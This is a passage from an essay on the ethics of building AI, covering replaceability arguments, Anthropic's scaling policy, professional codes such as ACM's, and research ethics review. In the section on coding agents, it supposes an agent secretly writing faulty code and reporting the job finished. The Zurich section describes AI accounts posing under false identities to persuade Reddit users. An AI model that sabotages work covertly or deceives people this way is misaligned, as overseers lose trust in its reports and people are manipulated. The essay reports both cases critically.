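Building has an expected harm of 90, and declining has an expected harm of 100 × *p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival builds if the team declines. On harm alone, building is better only if *p* is greater than 0.9. If the team is 80% sure that the rival would go ahead, it should decline, because 80 is less than 90, even though the rival will probably build and do more damage than the team would have.

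If the team's entry also speeds up other developers and adds 15 units of harm, building results in 105 units, which is worse than declining even if the rival is certain to build. The table also includes a team whose system would do half as much harm as the rival's.

| Harm from the team's own system | Harm from speeding up others | Total if the team builds | Building is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
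| 90 | 0 | 90 | *p* is above 0.90 |
| 90 | 15 | 105 | never |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | *p* is above 0.50 |
| 50 | 15 | 65 | *p* is above 0.65 |

A team that would halve the harm therefore has a much stronger case than one that would cut it by a tenth.

The probability *p* is the easiest of these numbers to estimate. If three capable suppliers bid for the second city's contract, each can be fairly sure that another would take it. Companies do get replaced. When human rights campaigners pressed the Canadian oil company Talisman to leave Sudan, an Indian company bought its stake. But people who want to build have a motive to overestimate *p*, and if they go ahead, they never find out what the rival would have done.

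To compare 90 with 100, the team needs evidence of how each builder's systems perform. The second city could get some by testing both models. If the careful team's model wrongly flags 5% of honest claims and the rival's flags 6%, the choice is between 4,900 suspended households and 5,880, and building is better only if *p* is above about 0.83. Nobody can run such a test for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a company's claim that its most advanced system will be a tenth less dangerous than a competitor's is a judgement.

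The extra 15 is harder still to know, because it depends on how competitors, investors and governments react to the team's entry, and they may have had other reasons to speed up. If the rival is certain to build, building is the better choice with an extra 5 but the worse one with an extra 15. The number could even be negative if the team's example makes other developers more careful.

### The case for building at the frontier

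Some AI companies defend their existence by arguing that careful developers should build what others would build anyway. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), the company's description of the values it wants its models to have, acknowledges that Anthropic is developing a technology it considers potentially one of the most dangerous in history, and calls this "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier, where the most capable systems are, than to leave it to developers less focused on safety.

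George would fill a single vacancy, but when Anthropic builds a frontier model, its competitors go on building theirs. It displaces them only by winning customers, staff or influence that they would have had. Much of its case therefore rests on making other developers' systems safer. Askell and Carlsmith say that commercial success lets the company do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. In the worked example's terms, they are betting that the effect on others reduces harm overall.

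Some evidence suggests that one developer can influence others. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, dates from September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which have served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. But those companies might have done something similar without Anthropic's example, and adopting a framework doesn't prove that a company's systems became safer.

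Askell and Carlsmith write that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but they still accept "full responsibility" for what Anthropic does in the world as it is. They don't use the bet to escape blame. Under the basic replaceability argument they would have an excuse, because people add no harm if a rival would have replaced them.

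### When rivals are less careful

The first scaling policy also committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

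The change weakens the original case for being at the frontier. Anthropic justified building by saying it would take more care than its rivals, and that difference shrinks if it relaxes a safeguard because they lack one. The company replies that it still has plans it expects to carry out whatever others do, and that it has separated these from stricter recommendations it thinks the whole industry should follow. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone who pushed for the change, adds that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The post concedes that people could easily have taken the old policy for a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

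Critics say that Anthropic has sped up the race it cites as a reason to build AI. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of suggesting to early investors and staff that they wouldn't push the frontier. Anthropic later released models, including Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerators* traces the problem to work on scaling up the GPT language models before Anthropic existed. Even a sympathetic commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an earlier statement of the strategy, called the risk of accelerating a race the most important point of disagreement.

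None of this shows how large the added harm is. But the critics also object to the words "coming regardless", and that objection doesn't depend on the size of Anthropic's effect. Powerful AI may be coming regardless of what any one company does partly because several companies reason this way. Each puts *p* close to 1 because it sees the others building, and its own work gives them the same reason to continue.

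Parfit discusses situations in which each person makes the best choice given what the others do, yet the group gets a worse result than it could have. He argues that people in these situations should each ask whether the group could do better by acting together, and should do that instead if they could persuade the others.

Careless developers can also easily use the argument. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on Glover, describes the worry that people would use bad versions of it to rationalise terrible behaviour. Glover's solution was that someone could consistently follow the principle in secret. A company that publishes its reasoning can't do that, and any competitor can describe itself as the careful one.

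The companies answer that they are trying to change what the whole industry does. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own, but will promote them by setting an example, working on unsolved technical problems, and lobbying on policy and through industry groups. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single AI company can slow down without help from regulators. Outsiders can partly test this answer by checking whether the companies support rules that would bind them as well as their competitors.

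### Competition with China

American executives and officials often name China as the rival, arguing that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will build the same systems. Chinese developers already make advanced models, so *p* is probably high. The other numbers are much less certain. The comparison between 90 and 100 depends partly on which government would misuse the technology more, and a Chinese engineer can make the same argument about the United States. American progress may also be one reason China invests more, which would increase the harm from speeding up others.

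Even if the United States should stay ahead in AI, it doesn't follow that any particular American company should build frontier systems. If four American companies are already at the frontier, the country's lead may hardly depend on whether a fifth joins them. Supporters of building can reply that competition among companies is what keeps a country ahead. They can also argue that neither the United States nor its rival would trust an agreement to slow down unless it could check that the other was complying.

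## What do professional codes ask of AI developers, and do they change decisions?

An engineer who expects the second city to hire the next applicant can't easily follow Parfit's advice to act together with the others, because she doesn't know who they are. A professional code could in principle help her, because if it rules out the job and every qualified engineer follows it, the city can't get its model from somebody else.

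Some research conferences have codes of their own, and many companies publish principles, but a professional code follows a person from job to job.

### What ACM asks

The Association for Computing Machinery revised its code in 2018, for the first time since 1992. ACM (2018) sets out 25 principles and makes the public good the main consideration throughout. Many of the principles, such as honesty about one's qualifications, would suit any profession, but several are relevant to deciding what to build.

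Under Principle 1.1, professionals should contribute to human well-being and, when the interests of different groups conflict, give more attention and priority to the less advantaged.

ACM's Principle 1.2 requires computing professionals to avoid harm. People who intentionally build harm into a system, as weapon makers do, must make sure it is ethically justified. People who cause harm unintentionally must undo or reduce it as far as they can. Anyone who sees signs of danger must report them, and may need to blow the whistle if leaders do nothing. ACM warns that careless reports can also do harm.

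ACM's Principle 2.5 calls for thorough evaluation of a system's risks, with "extraordinary care" for machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the people responsible must reassess them frequently as the system changes in use, or not deploy it. This partly answers Buchanan's objection to Weizenbaum that almost any research worth applying has side effects nobody can foresee. Under this rule, a team may release an unpredictable system if it has the staff and money to keep checking it. ACM doesn't say how often the checks should happen, or who should pay for them once the supplier's contract ends.

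Two other principles concern refusal. Principle 2.9, which is mainly about security, states that where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option "may be to not implement the system". Under principle 2.6, professionals should judge whether an assignment is advisable as well as feasible, and their own ethical judgement should be the final guide to whether they work on it. Under principle 3.1, managers must also explicitly consider the public good at every stage of a system, from research to retirement.

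### The IEEE and AAAI codes

The code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is much shorter. In the text reproduced by Idaho State University, members promise to put public safety, health and welfare first, to follow ethical design practices, and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. They also promise to improve public understanding of what new technologies, including "intelligent systems", mean for society. IEEE's board added the phrase "intelligent systems" in 2017. An engineer who reports a flaw in the fraud model could cite the duty to disclose danger. The code has no condition like ACM's on releasing systems with unpredictable risks.

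The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, adopted its code in January 2019. AAAI took ACM's text, changed "computing professional" to "AI professional" and kept most of the rest, including the rule on reassessing risks. One change to the privacy principle could affect a decision. ACM allows professionals to use personal information only for "legitimate ends" and without violating anyone's rights, whereas AAAI tells them to use it in accordance with the law. If the city can legally train a model on claimants' files, an AAAI member who does so complies with that sentence, but an ACM member must still consider whether the use is legitimate.

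Both societies add that people who gather information for one purpose shouldn't use it for another without consent. Read strictly, this rule forbids training a fraud model on forms that claimants filled in to get help with rent, unless checking for fraud was part of the purpose from the start, as the city would presumably say it was.

### Who has to follow the codes

ACM intends its code for anyone whose use of computing affects others, but requires only its members to commit to it. IEEE members also agree to follow their society's code when they join, according to IEEE's *Ethical Guidelines & Policies*. In most countries, programmers can work their whole careers without joining either society.

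Under the procedure ACM published in 2022, people normally have 180 days after an alleged violation to complain. The chair of the ethics committee can drop the complaint, offer the member a way to make amends, or start a preliminary inquiry. If the chair then finds a violation, penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. A member who disputes the penalty can have a hearing before ACM's governing council, where three quarters of the council must vote for any sanction. ACM may offer a three-person panel instead. ACM now sends appeals to a committee, whereas its president used to decide them alone.

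Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, reported in 2023 that the ACM received 5 to 10 complaints a year under its code of ethics, while its committee on publishing ethics and plagiarism received about 100. Of the complaints under the code, 2 to 5 a year fell within its scope and came with enough evidence to investigate. There may be few complaints because members rarely break the code, or because the people they harm have never heard of it.

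The time limit also works badly in the benefit-fraud case. If a team skips its evaluation in January and a charity spends the next year working out why families keep losing their payments, the complaint will be late, and the chair may decline to hear it. Even a successful complaint would not get the families their rent money, because ACM deals only with breaches of its policies.

### Applying the ACM code to the fraud model

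ACM works through its example cases in four steps: consider the stakeholders, analyse how the code applies, review the possible actions, and evaluate the decision. An engineer can use the same steps for the two cities.

The developer would list the claimants, the caseworkers and the residents whose taxes pay for the benefits. The ACM suggests asking what further details would help, but she would learn why missing documents matter only if she thought to ask a caseworker.

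Several duties are then fairly clear. She must tell the benefits office that about three in four flags will be wrong, because the ACM code requires full disclosure of a system's limitations. She must also report the problem with missing documents. Claimants must have some way to challenge a decision, since principle 1.4 requires redress even when the process is careful. Someone must also keep checking the model after launch.

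The code also counts heavily against the second city's plan to stop payments on a flag alone. It requires professionals to minimise harm whether or not they intend it, and most of the 4,900 honest households would keep their rent money if a caseworker read each flagged file first. The review would take staff time, and the city would go on paying the 1,600 fraudulent claims a little longer. Principle 1.1 gives the honest households' interests extra weight because they are poor.

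The first city, where a flag only prompts a second reading, is much harder to judge. Recovering stolen money and leaving poor people alone both serve the public good, but the ACM code doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other or whether 25% correct flags is enough. It also doesn't define whether a claimant who reported her wages a month late has committed fraud. Principle 2.9 applies because anyone with the error rates can predict some harm, but it only states that not building the system "may be" the best option. Two conscientious engineers could agree on all the facts, read the code carefully, and still make opposite decisions about taking the job.

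*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) cites research that found such frameworks often give developers little they can act on. ACM does not present its code as "an algorithm for solving ethical problems". A rule precise enough to decide the fraud case would be useless to someone who writes software for pacemakers. A vague code can also help an engineer who has already made up her mind, because she can present her objection to her manager as her profession's and not just her own.

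### Does reading the code change what people choose?

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short scenarios to 63 third-year software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. They took the scenarios from a programmers' forum, an earlier study of business students and two news stories. One story was the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a diesel car's emissions only when it detected an official test. The researchers favoured scenarios that had divided a pilot group, because a code can't change many answers to a question that everyone already gets right.

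Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 scenarios, for students or for professionals. The result for students held when the researchers left out two who had barely looked at the code.

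In the Volkswagen scenario, however, none of the 19 students who afterwards mentioned recognising the story had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. If recalling the scandal made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in only about one in 77 studies (*p* = .013). Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the researchers could not make the same comparison for professionals.

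The published counts label the two answers A and B. A must be the willing answer, because 47 students chose B and only 44 had not mentioned the scandal.

| Volkswagen scenario | Would write it | Unsure | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students shown the code | 5 | 1 | 23 |
| Students not shown it | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| Professionals shown the code | 21 | 1 | 27 |
| Professionals not shown it | 21 | 3 | 32 |

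40% of the professionals said they would write software to cheat a test, including 21 of the 49 who had just seen a professional code that prohibits dishonest conduct.

The study doesn't establish that news stories work better than codes, because the researchers didn't choose at random who would remember Volkswagen, and students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways. People also learn from a scandal that cheats get caught. The affair had cost Volkswagen about $30 billion by 2017, and a student who recalled that might have refused out of caution. McNamara and colleagues suggest the comparison with news stories only as an idea for future research.

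### What the scenarios can and can't show

The experiment's small size limits its main result. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would often have missed a shift of less than 25 percentage points on any one scenario. On the scenario about collecting user data, for example, 56% of all participants who saw the code chose answer B, compared with 42% of those who didn't. This difference could be chance or a real effect that the study was too small to confirm.

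The comparison group had also just read that their employer cared about ethics, and some of them probably already knew the ACM code. The experiment therefore tested whether reading the code for a few minutes adds anything to a general reminder about ethics. It couldn't test the effect of studying a code for a term or working for years among people who take it seriously.

Scenarios measure what people say they would do. People usually describe themselves as better than they are, which makes the 40% more worrying. But a developer at work has options the questionnaire didn't offer, such as asking a lawyer or stalling until the request goes away.

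*Codes of ethics in IT* (Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues, 2025) reports a later randomised trial with 225 students and professionals. The researchers presented the 2018 ACM code in a multimedia format and again found no measurable difference in the answers. This makes it less likely that simply reading the code has a large effect. The researchers call their presentation passive and recommend testing more active kinds of exposure.

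Research in other fields is more mixed. McNamara and colleagues list several studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and others that found no effect. They also cite Harrington's 1996 study, which found that codes did little to stop staff misusing computers and that a tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect. If that holds for developers, an engineer who believes her part is small may read the code and still conclude that it doesn't apply to her.

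### What medicine has that AI lacks

When Mittelstadt (2019) wrote *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, at least 84 initiatives had published statements of principle for AI, many of which resembled the principles of medical ethics. He argues that doctors' codes work because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

The first is a shared aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to be well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and employees of private companies answer mainly to shareholders. Mittelstadt acknowledges that hospitals also have budgets, but argues that strict regulation keeps them from sacrificing patients' interests for money. He accepts that developers of public-sector systems may have an implicit duty to the public. In the benefit-fraud case, however, the public includes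 both the claimant who could lose her rent money and the taxpayer who wants fraud stopped.

Medicine also has a long professional history, much of it a response to disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI is younger, and its standards might improve as medicine's did. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was paternalistic, and doctors improved it over time. Mittelstadt agrees that AI developers could write stronger standards, but he expects it to be difficult because developers come from many disciplines, work in large international teams, and may never see how their decisions affect people.

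Medicine also has proven methods for turning principles into practice. Doctors rarely reason from a principle such as "do good" at the bedside, because hospital policies and earlier cases have already made it specific. Developers get words like "fairness" and have to interpret them alone. The city could call its model fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of honest claimants in every neighbourhood, or if it applied the same test to everybody, whatever the result. A developer could sincerely hold either view, and the two can require different models. Methods such as value-sensitive design address this problem, though Mittelstadt notes that researchers had mostly tried them in universities, where people are more receptive to such questions than in business.

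Finally, medicine can enforce its rules. A negligent doctor can lose her licence and face a lawsuit, while a programmer whom ACM expels can keep working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes helped only where organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them. This fits the two experiments with the ACM code, in which participants faced no consequences for ignoring it.

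The law has changed since 2019. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets obligations according to a system's level of risk. These fall mainly on organisations, so they do more to hold the benefits office and its supplier accountable than to give an individual engineer a professional standing like a doctor's.

In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal looks instead to tools within private industry, because American legislators had been reluctant to act. She considers three: company codes of conduct, published statements of a system's likely impact, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection answers part of Mittelstadt's complaint, since he worries that developers can suffer serious consequences for acting well. Codes and impact statements depend more on companies' willingness to bind themselves, which he doubts.

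### Should developers need a licence?

One of Mittelstadt's proposals is to license AI developers. He finds it odd that countries license the professions that provide public services but not the people who build systems to replace those professionals' judgement. He would start with developers of high-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police, and this would cover the developers of the fraud model.

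Unlike an ordinary code, a licensing requirement could deter the person the engineer expects the city to hire in her place. If the city could hire only licensed engineers, and the licensing board forbade them to build systems that stop payments automatically, that person would also be risking their livelihood. The city could still hire engineers abroad or buy a finished product, unless the law covered those too.

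Licensing faces serious practical difficulties. It isn't obvious who would need a licence on a project that involves statisticians, programmers, data suppliers and a product manager. Mittelstadt himself points out that investigators can rarely trace a fault to one member of a team. A board would also have to judge people against a standard of competent practice, which he says AI lacks. Supporters could answer that boards help create such standards by deciding cases, as medical boards did. Earlier proposals to license computing professionals have had limited uptake.

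Licensing might also penalise the wrong person. The head of the benefits office decided to stop payments, and striking off an engineer wouldn't reverse that decision. Mittelstadt sees this problem and argues that AI ethics has to cover businesses and organisations as well as individuals. An engineer who could lose her licence would at least have a strong reason to put her objections in writing.

### When AI agents do the work

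Licences and codes assume that a person does the work, but developers now give much of it to coding agents. These AI systems write, test and change software over many steps with limited supervision.

Developers instruct coding agents through configuration files, often written in ordinary prose. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examines 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public software projects. The researchers used two language models to find statements that matched any of Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and checked samples by hand. They found such statements in 39.4% of the files. That figure probably overstates how often developers were thinking about ethics, because an instruction to keep passwords out of a log counts as protecting privacy.

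The researchers then read 702 samples closely. Developers, project maintainers or community members appeared in 57% of them, and end users or society in only 20%. Rules about fairness mostly concerned translation and access for disabled people, and none of the 93 files in that group dealt with discrimination or bias. An agent that works on the city's fraud model might therefore be told to ask before deleting a file but given no rules about claimants who lack documents. This is partly to be expected, because the files exist to guide work on code and a team may deal with claimants elsewhere. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether agents obey the rules.

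ACM's principles for human professionals still apply to people who assign this work to agents. An engineer who has an agent write the document-checking module must evaluate the result and report its risks, just as if she had written it herself, though she may know much less about it. Of the 95 files on accountability that Gao and colleagues examined, 57 required a person to approve the agent's actions beforehand, and only 15 included an instruction to review the output. Someone who approves hundreds of changes a day has formally taken responsibility for them without evaluating them as ACM asks.

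An agent might also do poor work without saying so. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to write the code that stops payments in the second city. If its training has made it reluctant to harm people, it might refuse openly, or it might write faulty code and report that the job is finished. Some developers already guard against such false reports, whatever their cause. In one file that Gao and colleagues read, a developer tells the agent not to "deliver partial work and call it done".

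The ACM's code lets a human professional openly refuse an assignment on ethical grounds, but it also requires honesty, so she can't accept the work and secretly do it badly. Glover had the same objection to the scientist who planned to work slowly in a weapons laboratory. The practical reason for the rule also applies to a model, whether or not it can have a conscience, because a supervisor can respond to a refusal but not to hidden sabotage.

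Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, argue that AI systems already display professional ethics of a sort when they translate, write code or give medical advice, and that these can conflict with general ethics. They propose testing models on series of slightly different scenarios and examining what the models produce. A developer could run such tests thousands of times and examine the work itself, whereas McNamara and colleagues had only people's stated intentions. If the tests revealed a fault, a professional body could do little about it. ACM can expel an engineer who signs off careless work, but its complaints procedure covers members, not companies, and only a developer with access to the model can retrain it.

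## Does ethics review change what researchers do?

A professional body like ACM usually learns about harmful work only after somebody complains. Ethics review comes earlier, while researchers still need grant money, a place at a conference, or permission to experiment on people.

### What university boards leave out

At American universities, researchers who want to study people must first get approval from an institutional review board (IRB). The board checks, for example, whether participants will give consent and whether the researchers will keep participants' data safe. Most AI research never goes through this review. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* that boards such as Stanford's have authority only over research about human beings. These boards don't count the study of an algorithm as such research, even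 if a judge may one day use the algorithm to set bail.

Under US federal regulations, a board that does review an AI project should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The text is on eCFR, the government's online collection of its regulations.

One argument for this limit is that a board that could block a study because of what politicians might do with the results would have great power over which questions scholars may ask. Even Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, a page that argues for broader review, calls the worry about overreach reasonable because almost every action carries some risk.

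But the limit also excludes most of the important concerns in the benefit-fraud case. If a university team offered to build the model, a board could ask whether claimants had agreed to the use of their records and who could read them. Under the limit, it should not consider the 4,900 honest households that would lose their income if the city stopped payments to everyone the model flagged, because that harm comes from applying the research.

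Researchers who prepare for this kind of review may also learn to look only for the harms it covers. In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Stanford bioethicist David Magnus describes a project on wearable robots. The team had thought carefully about every risk to the people who would test the robots in the lab, but had not considered the privacy problems of wearing them in everyday life.

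Many studies of online communities may not go through a board either. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an institutional review board or something similar. Some of the others may have had approval but not reported it.

### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They wanted to find out whether language models could change people's minds. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments.

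To tailor some of the arguments, the researchers had another model guess each person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the prompt, in which the researchers told the model not to worry about privacy and gave the false reason that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

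The AI accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released. In 43% of them, the model claimed an identity or experience of its own to make its argument more credible. The researchers who ran the accounts told the moderators that they had checked every comment to make sure it was harmless.

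This experiment had human subjects, so it is the kind of research that review boards exist to oversee, though this board worked under Swiss rather than American rules. The university's ethics committee considered the plan in April 2024, as one of four proposed studies, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". The university told 404 Media that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

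The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, so to follow the committee's advice, the researchers would have had to ask the moderators for permission. The moderators say they would have refused. The committee had found the main problem seven months before the experiment began, but its advice was not legally binding, and the researchers went ahead.

In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the CMV Mod Team reports that the researchers also switched from the values-based arguments the committee had authorised to personalised ones, without consulting it again. The researchers had mentioned a provision for group applications, which let them apply before they had settled the details of each study. A committee approving such an application would know little about what the studies would involve.

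Nobody seems to have supervised the experiment once it started. The university told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible, because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the study afterwards. But the team cited the university's approval number when it finally wrote to the moderators, and the university committee later reported that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. When a researcher leaves, somebody has to either tell them that their approval has lapsed or keep supervising the study.

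Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, described in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) what she would have asked if she had reviewed the study. She would have wanted to know whether the risks were no greater than those of daily life, whether any other method could answer the question, and whether the knowledge justified going without consent. She would also have required the researchers to tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Because the study took place in a community, she would have required the moderators' permission too, much as researchers ask a school before they study its pupils.

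The experiment probably fails at least two of these tests. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had recently studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. The researchers could reply that they ran the study to see how people react in a live argument, which a copy can't show. They have a much weaker answer on risk, since Hurst thought the study probably couldn't have been called low-risk when it involved posing as a trauma therapist.

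She conceded, however, that she might not have foreseen the AI pretending to be a therapist or an abuse victim. No committee can assess a risk that neither it nor the researchers have thought of. But this team read each comment, so it saw the false identities as they appeared. A requirement to stop and report anything unexpected would have covered the false identities, if the committee could enforce it.

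The university and its critics also disagreed about what counts as harm. In reply to the moderators' complaint, the committee called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to the importance of the findings. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The harm to any one person who read a false comment may have been small, but the loss of trust affects everyone who uses the forum, including people the researchers never replied to, so a board that looks only for harm to participants will miss it.

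After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. The university has said its committee will review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities in advance.

### Tying review to grant money

AI researchers who don't need an ethics board's approval usually still need funding, and many funders ask applicants how their work will affect society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) argues that applicants have little incentive to mention harms, because funders' criteria tend to refer only to "public benefit" or similar terms. Mentioning a risk may therefore put an applicant at a disadvantage.

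*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes ethics review in that European Union research programme. Applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues, and outside experts then screened many of the proposals that were in line for funding.

Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover the harms to society that its IRB leaves out. Researchers who win certain AI grants can't have the money until they complete these steps:

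1. With their grant proposal, applicants submit a statement of at least a page about the project's main risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to other countries. They also state what researchers in their field should do about such risks, and how their own design does it.
2. The funder judges the proposals on merit as usual and passes on the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The applicants see only the comments.
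4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some projects and asks the other applicants to respond.
5. Those applicants reply in writing, often with new commitments, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or concludes that it can't support the project.
6. The panel makes a recommendation to the funder, which takes the final decision and releases the money.

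The organisers added the requirement to describe a remedy after early applicants named risks and then argued that they were unlikely.

One proposal was for AI tutors that would learn how to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that such a system could score well by focusing on the students who were easiest to keep and neglecting those most likely to drop out, who are often poor. The researchers committed to working with experts on educational equity and testing the system with diverse groups. The panel also asked whether schools might use the system to replace teachers, so the researchers promised to design it for use with a teacher in the room.

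Some commitments were less concrete. Another team, which wanted to detect stress in people at work, named surveillance by oppressive employers as a risk but promised little more than to take privacy seriously. The panel asked which design features would address the risk, and the team eventually promised to explain its privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although employers who want to monitor staff can ignore the explanation.

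### Did the Stanford projects change?

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the applicants for all six large grants and ten of the small ones to respond to its comments. For 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised at least one ethical issue that the applicants had not mentioned. Applicants most often wrote about who was missing from their data, while panel members most often raised harms to particular groups.

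Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the researchers behind the small grants and heard from 23 of the 35 projects. All respondents were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project.

"Willing" included people who would take part only if they had to. Among those whose projects the panel had cleared without a response, 37% gave that answer. According to the published counts, the 58% was 15 out of 26 people, and five of those 15 only "somewhat" agreed. With so few answers, the organisers' margin of error runs from 37% to 77%.

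Survey respondents said whether the process had influenced the design, but they were not asked whether the design improved as a result. Bernstein, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, went further in Stanford's question-and-answer article, saying that the process had benefited the design of half the projects. That may be true, but someone would have to judge the designs to find out.

Interviews with 16 of the researchers clarify what "influenced" meant. Four could name something specific they had changed. One of these said the panel's strong reaction had led the team to consider making privacy the central question of research that was originally about buildings. Six were at too early a stage to name a change but expected one. Five saw no effect, and the last said there might have been one if the team had not already collected its data.

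About a quarter of the people interviewed could point to a change, which is well below 58% but still a lot for a process that requires only a page of writing. One engineer said his team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for their technology because they didn't want to be embarrassed in front of the panel.

These are the researchers' own accounts, given soon after the panel had helped decide whether they got funding. People from outside the panel and the funding programme conducted the interviews, but a grateful or cautious researcher might still overstate the effect. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of how the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and no comparison group of similar projects that went without review. A few respondents had applied because the grant included ethics review, so they were probably keener on it than most.

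The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals. Its members say they want to improve projects and would recommend refusal only as a last resort. Refusing colleagues at one's own university is also awkward, and the panel keeps its first comments anonymous to protect those relationships. The 41 approvals don't show whether every risky project became acceptable or the panel was reluctant to say no.

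By November 2024 the organisers had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Stanford HAI (2024), the institute whose grants the panel reviews, told the US National Science Foundation that bias had come up in 80% of its projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Applicants now get a template with questions such as what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions. Many of the first-year researchers had asked for this kind of help.

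The submission has no new figures on how many projects changed, but it describes one that went well beyond its original plan. While writing its statement, a team developing software to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel wanted stronger safeguards than the team had offered. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and came back to the panel for more help. The organisers then began work on a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

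### The fraud model before the panel

Suppose a Stanford team applies for a grant to build the fraud model with the first city, where a flag only prompts a caseworker to reread the file. In its statement, the team might name the risk that past investigators looked harder at some neighbourhoods, and promise to check a random sample of claims as well as the flagged ones. A sociologist on the panel might then ask who applies without the right documents. The team would have to ask caseworkers, and would learn before choosing its data that some of these applicants have fled violent homes.

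Stanford also asks applicants to imagine that a company outside their control copies the work. The second city, which stops payments on a flag alone, is a fair example of this. The team could promise not to license its model for that purpose, a firmer commitment than the stress-detection team made.

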